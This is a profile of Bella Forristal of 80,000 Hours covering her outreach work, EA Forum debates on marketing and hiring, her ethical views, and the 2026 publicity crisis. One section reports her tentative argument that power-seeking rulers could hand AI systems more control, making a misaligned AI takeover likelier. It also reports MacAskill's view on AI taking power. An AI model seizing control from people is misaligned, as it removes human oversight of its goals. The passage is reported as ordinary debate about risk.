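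The book came out in the United States on 26 May 2026 and in Britain two days later. In *We've Been Blown Away by the Support for Our Book Launch* (2026), 80,000 Hours collected praise from writers and former users, many of whom already admired its work. Rutger Bregman, who has written a similar book, called it a "lifesaver" for graduates trying to avoid a soul-crushing career. Andy Masley recommended it to everyone, but he had not yet read the new edition and was mostly praising the original.

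The American publisher describes Todd's *80,000 Hours* (2026) as a "National Bestseller" and quotes *The Economist*, "Original and helpful". The label suggests that Forristal's team achieved its aim of getting onto at least one bestseller list. But the publisher names no list and gives no sales figure, so it is unclear how close the book is to 200,000 readers. A British paperback is due in March 2027.

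### The growth team in late 2026

80,000 Hours had 32 permanent staff in spring 2025, when Forristal answered questions about the engagement specialist job. By February 2026 it had 50, and marketing and growth had gone from two people to three.

Forristal still had the same role in November 2026. The 80,000 Hours staff page listed three other people with growth, marketing or outreach titles at that time. Mastroddi, who had worked in marketing and outreach at Oxford University for more than a decade, was Marketing Lead. Ailbhe Treacy, a former theatre and television producer, was Outreach Specialist, and Victoria Brook was Strategic Growth Analyst. Nobody had the title of engagement specialist. The video staff were Messinger, Floyd, Brooks and Sage Bergerson, who handles operations. The page doesn't show who reports to whom, so it is unclear whether Treacy and Brook report directly to Forristal.

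## What has she argued in public about outreach, careers and AI?

Forristal made her broadest public argument in "Yes, The World is Broken. No, You're Not Helpless", an 18-minute talk at TEDxOxford. The talk probably dates from 2023 or 2024, because its entry in Class Central's online course catalogue, *Yes, The World is Broken*, lists her as Head of Marketing. She had given it by 25 September 2024, when Muluzi published an interview that mentions it.

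She told Muluzi that many people her age look at poverty, inequality, war and factory farming and feel unable to solve them. They seem to have two options, to ignore the problems or to live with the stress and guilt of not fixing them. For most of her life she had felt guilty and powerless. Her talk presented a third option, but she did not describe it in the interview. According to Class Central, she stressed the importance of taking a first step and suggested practical ways to help. She probably meant choosing one problem and working on part of it, which is roughly what 80,000 Hours advises, but neither account gives her reasoning.

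### Competing for attention

The talk also covered how to communicate ideas about doing good, and Forristal later criticised how her own movement does this. On 2 December 2025 she wrote in *Bella's Quick takes* that people in effective altruism were trying to win the "attention arms race" by not playing, and that this could be a mistake. She argued that:

1. The movement's ideas and culture formed in the early 2010s, when people read and watched very different things online.
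2. It has reacted too little to changes in where people get their ideas, and has fallen behind.
3. Its culture is calm, rational and dry, which makes it hard to get noticed now.
4. If it doesn't adapt, it risks becoming increasingly irrelevant.

She concluded that the movement should consider a push to update its messages and how it delivers them. Few people would dispute that online habits have changed since the early 2010s, but she gave no figures on whether the movement has fallen behind.

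Many readers disagreed with her. A commenter called Kestrel argued that effective altruism is largely about "doing boring stuff (that works)", so it attracts people who dislike heavy marketing, stay for a long time and contribute a lot. Kestrel thought ordinary marketing might drive these people away, and added that the School for Moral Ambition already offered a more heavily marketed version of the same ideas. Kestrel also cited a conference that weekend for 3,000 people, the movement's largest ever, as evidence that it was not becoming irrelevant.

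The conference shows that the existing community is active, but not how many young people have never heard of it. Another commenter, QuantumForest, pointed out that people have to come across an idea somewhere before they read a book about it or go to a conference. Data on whether more committed members leave after big campaigns could test Kestrel's worry about losing them, but nobody offered any, and Forristal did not reply to the worry in the thread. The next day Kestrel said the worry applied mostly to outreach for effective altruism itself, and that marketing for particular causes, especially AI safety, was going well. If so, the worry is a weaker objection to the AI in Context videos than to the 2026 book.

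Yarrow Bouchard thought that investing in short videos and posts, such as those on TikTok and Twitter, would be "good money chasing after bad". Bouchard thought long video essays could work, but that the best ones can take an experienced creator more than a year of full-time work. Forristal said she would be "super excited" about such essays and that their creators had heavily inspired AI in Context, but that its videos took a lot of time and resources. She also asked what was wrong with short formats.

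Bouchard's answer relied mostly on the journalist Ezra Klein, who argued in 2022 that Twitter encourages blunt, distracted thinking and that no broad measure of social progress had clearly improved since social media arrived. Someone called gergo replied that the harm a platform does is a separate question from whether it can attract people cheaply. This is a good reply, because Klein's argument is about Twitter's effect on its users and has little to do with recruitment.

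A few days before citing Klein, Bouchard had also asked gergo for evidence that creators can get viewers to leave a platform for something longer. Bouchard recalled sketch comedians with large TikTok followings who had gained hardly any viewers on YouTube. In response, gergo cited stories collected by Amplify, a marketing group, about people who took significant action after seeing a social media advert. Some people gergo had met were doing impressive work after first seeing an 80,000 Hours advert.

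Short formats worked in these stories and failed in Bouchard's, but neither set shows how often they work. The successes are also weaker evidence about short videos that people watch for fun, because they came from adverts, which can ask for an email address on the spot. gergo acknowledged that research was still far from showing how to attract the most talent per dollar.

Pablo, another commenter, suggested that people in the movement might be avoiding the contest because they accept the "fidelity model" of spreading ideas. On this view, channels that preserve an idea's detail are better, because people easily misunderstand a simplified version and pass on the mistake. Forristal had named a similar risk, "idea inoculation", in 2023.

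Eli Rose thought videos could be light-hearted and still convey the ideas well, especially if they were sincere. QuantumForest gave the example of a chart from Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages donations, which shows that the same gift could help 100 times more people if it went to the right place. gergo argued that a short clip contains less information but need not be inaccurate, and can lead people to something longer. Bouchard doubted that clips lead people to longer material. Researchers could also test the accuracy claim by comparing what people believe after watching a clip and after reading an article, but nobody in the discussion cited such a test.

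That same month, Forristal raised her own doubts with Pitner about whether digital marketing finds the right people. These doubts are consistent with wanting the movement to compete for attention, because a video people choose to watch may attract a different audience from an advert. But they do mean that winning more attention may not bring in many people who go on to change careers.

### Whether people should still apply

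More outreach may also attract more people than there are jobs for. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, SiobhanBall (2025) wrote that she had applied for about 25 jobs since January. Most had attracted 300 to 400 candidates, and one, at Open Philanthropy, had attracted more than 1,200. She warned that repeated calls to consider a high-impact career could start to look "pyramid-schemey" if the movement could not employ the people it attracted. She wanted organisations to search shared databases and their professional networks before running long open hiring rounds. She added that if she were hiring, she might tell people who weren't confident they were a good fit not to bother applying.

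Forristal replied that well-known organisations might get many applicants, but she bet that "tons of roles" got very few or no applications from readers of the EA Forum. The 80,000 Hours job board had 715 vacancies at the time, and she estimated that only 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves effective altruists, too few to supply hundreds of applicants for every job.

Her arithmetic holds up even on generous assumptions. If 2,000 of these people were looking for work and each applied for 25 jobs on the board, as many as SiobhanBall had applied for in total, they would submit 50,000 applications, or about 70 per job. But SiobhanBall replied that she was counting all applicants, including those outside the movement. SiobhanBall's count is more useful to someone deciding whether to apply, because they would compete with everyone, though one commenter said that most of the 1,200 applications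 would have been very low effort.

SiobhanBall asked whether any paid job on the board really received few or no applications. Forristal did not have the data, because employers do their own hiring. Her own five rounds at 80,000 Hours had drawn between 91 and 137 applicants each, with an average of 111. This is about a third of what SiobhanBall had typically seen, but still a lot of competition for one job.

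Forristal also objected to telling unsure people not to apply. She thought people found it very hard to judge their own fit, and that women, people from ethnic minorities and people with certain personalities were much more likely to rule themselves out. She often cared more about general strengths, such as judgement and organisation, than about experience in the role, but experience is easier to describe in an advert. A warning could therefore put off some of her favourite candidates. SiobhanBall replied that applicants might know their own abilities best and that employers shouldn't second-guess them.

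Forristal disagreed and cited seven stories that a colleague had written up. SiobhanBall accepted that some people underrate themselves. The stories are evidence that this happens, but not of how common it is or how often such people get the job when they apply.

Lauren, whose organisation advertises animal advocacy jobs, offered better data on whether employers struggle to hire. Between 2021 and 2024 it published about 3,000 jobs, including about 380 it considered high-impact. Employers reposted 18% of the high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5% of the others. This suggests that a hiring round can attract plenty of applicants and still fail, as Forristal's search for marketers did in 2024. The figures are less encouraging for applicants, because employers may be turning down people who could do the work, as SiobhanBall suspected.

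Forristal's own career partly supports both of them. In *Student group organising is hard and important* (2025), she wrote that many organisers have never had a formal job, have a degree to finish, and work without a manager or an office. She still encouraged suitable people to try organising, and said that 80,000 Hours had approached her only because its staff met her at an event she attended as an organiser. So personal contact helped her get the job, much as SiobhanBall recommended. But Forristal had also doubted that she was qualified, and might never have applied if 80,000 Hours had told unsure people in the advert not to apply.

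Her colleague Conor argued that the world's problems need far more people even if effective altruism organisations have enough applicants, and that almost all high-impact jobs are elsewhere. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (February 2026), Nick later asked how the organisation's message fitted with vacancies that seemed to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials. Conor's distinction is sound, but a problem can need more workers even when nobody has the money to pay them.

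### Animals, ethics and AI

In April 2024 Forristal listed her interests on her Forum profile as animal advocacy, moral circle expansion (extending moral concern to more kinds of beings) and normative ethics (the study of how people should act). By November 2026 her profile listed AI safety first, followed by animal advocacy and ethics or metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true). Between those dates, her employer had turned towards AI. She has not explained the new order, which could reflect her job, a change in her own views or both.

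She has said much more about animals and ethics than about AI. In her Forum comments, she estimated that animal welfare was 100 times more neglected than global development and guessed that it was a far larger problem. In a poll on whether morality is objective, she placed herself halfway towards full disagreement. She had been a committed moral realist before 2021, but then tried hard to find a basis for that view that didn't feel arbitrary and could not.

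She also strongly agreed with the argument that people who believe their project helps the world most should regularly face the horrors of factory farming and explain why their project matters more. This challenge would also apply to her employer, 80,000 Hours, since it has chosen to focus on AI, but she did not make that point.

The forecasts behind that bet are from 80,000 Hours, and Forristal does not appear to have published her own estimate of when AGI will arrive or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The 80,000 Hours author archive lists no article about AI under her name.

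Her most substantial remark on AI is a short comment from 19 May 2026, in reply to *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026). Longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future. Hutchinson had noticed that many of them now worried less about AI killing everyone and more about a small group using it to seize extreme power.

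Forristal suggested that the two dangers might be connected. A totalitarian ruler might give an AI system more control to stay in power. If the system's goals conflicted with people's, it would then be more likely to take over, or could do so sooner, which would increase the risk of extinction. She added, "more vaguely", that it was "bad news for alignment efforts" if governments or anyone else seeking power expected advanced AI to help them. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

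Hutchinson called this a good point. The mechanism is plausible, but a ruler who fears losing power also has a strong reason to keep an AI system obedient. Forristal did not discuss which effect would be larger. Will MacAskill, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in the same discussion that humanity would probably survive even if AI took power from it. If he is right, her mechanism makes humanity more likely to lose control of the future but adds less to the risk of extinction.

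She offered the idea tentatively, as a possible explanation for other people's priorities. In an earlier Forum poll, she had leaned slightly towards preventing extinction over improving the futures in which humanity survives, mainly because she doubted that work on improving those futures would achieve much.

### The publicity crisis of September 2026

In mid-September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name, after several prominent people called for slower AI development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, accused groups linked to the movement of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Critics of the administration called the attacks a distraction from growing public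 concern about AI, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

Geoffrey Miller (2026), in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, called this the most serious publicity crisis in the movement's history, worse than FTX's collapse. Forristal replied that it might be, but views of the Wikipedia page on effective altruism suggested otherwise. In a comparison she posted on X on 22 September, the latest rise in views looked smaller than the one in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, and much smaller than the one after FTX collapsed. She said interest still seemed to be rising over the longer term, but views had fallen a lot within the previous 30 days.

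Miller doubted that angry partisans would look up the movement on Wikipedia before attacking it. Another commenter thought page views might measure how many people were engaging deeply, which could differ from the size of the crisis. Forristal agreed that her measure was imperfect and might be systematically wrong, but said it was the most accurate she knew of.

Her figures are reasonable evidence that fewer people looked up effective altruism than after FTX, but they don't measure how many had formed a bad opinion of it, which was Miller's main concern. She also made the comparison only about a week after the attacks began. The movement was still facing accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour in November, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).
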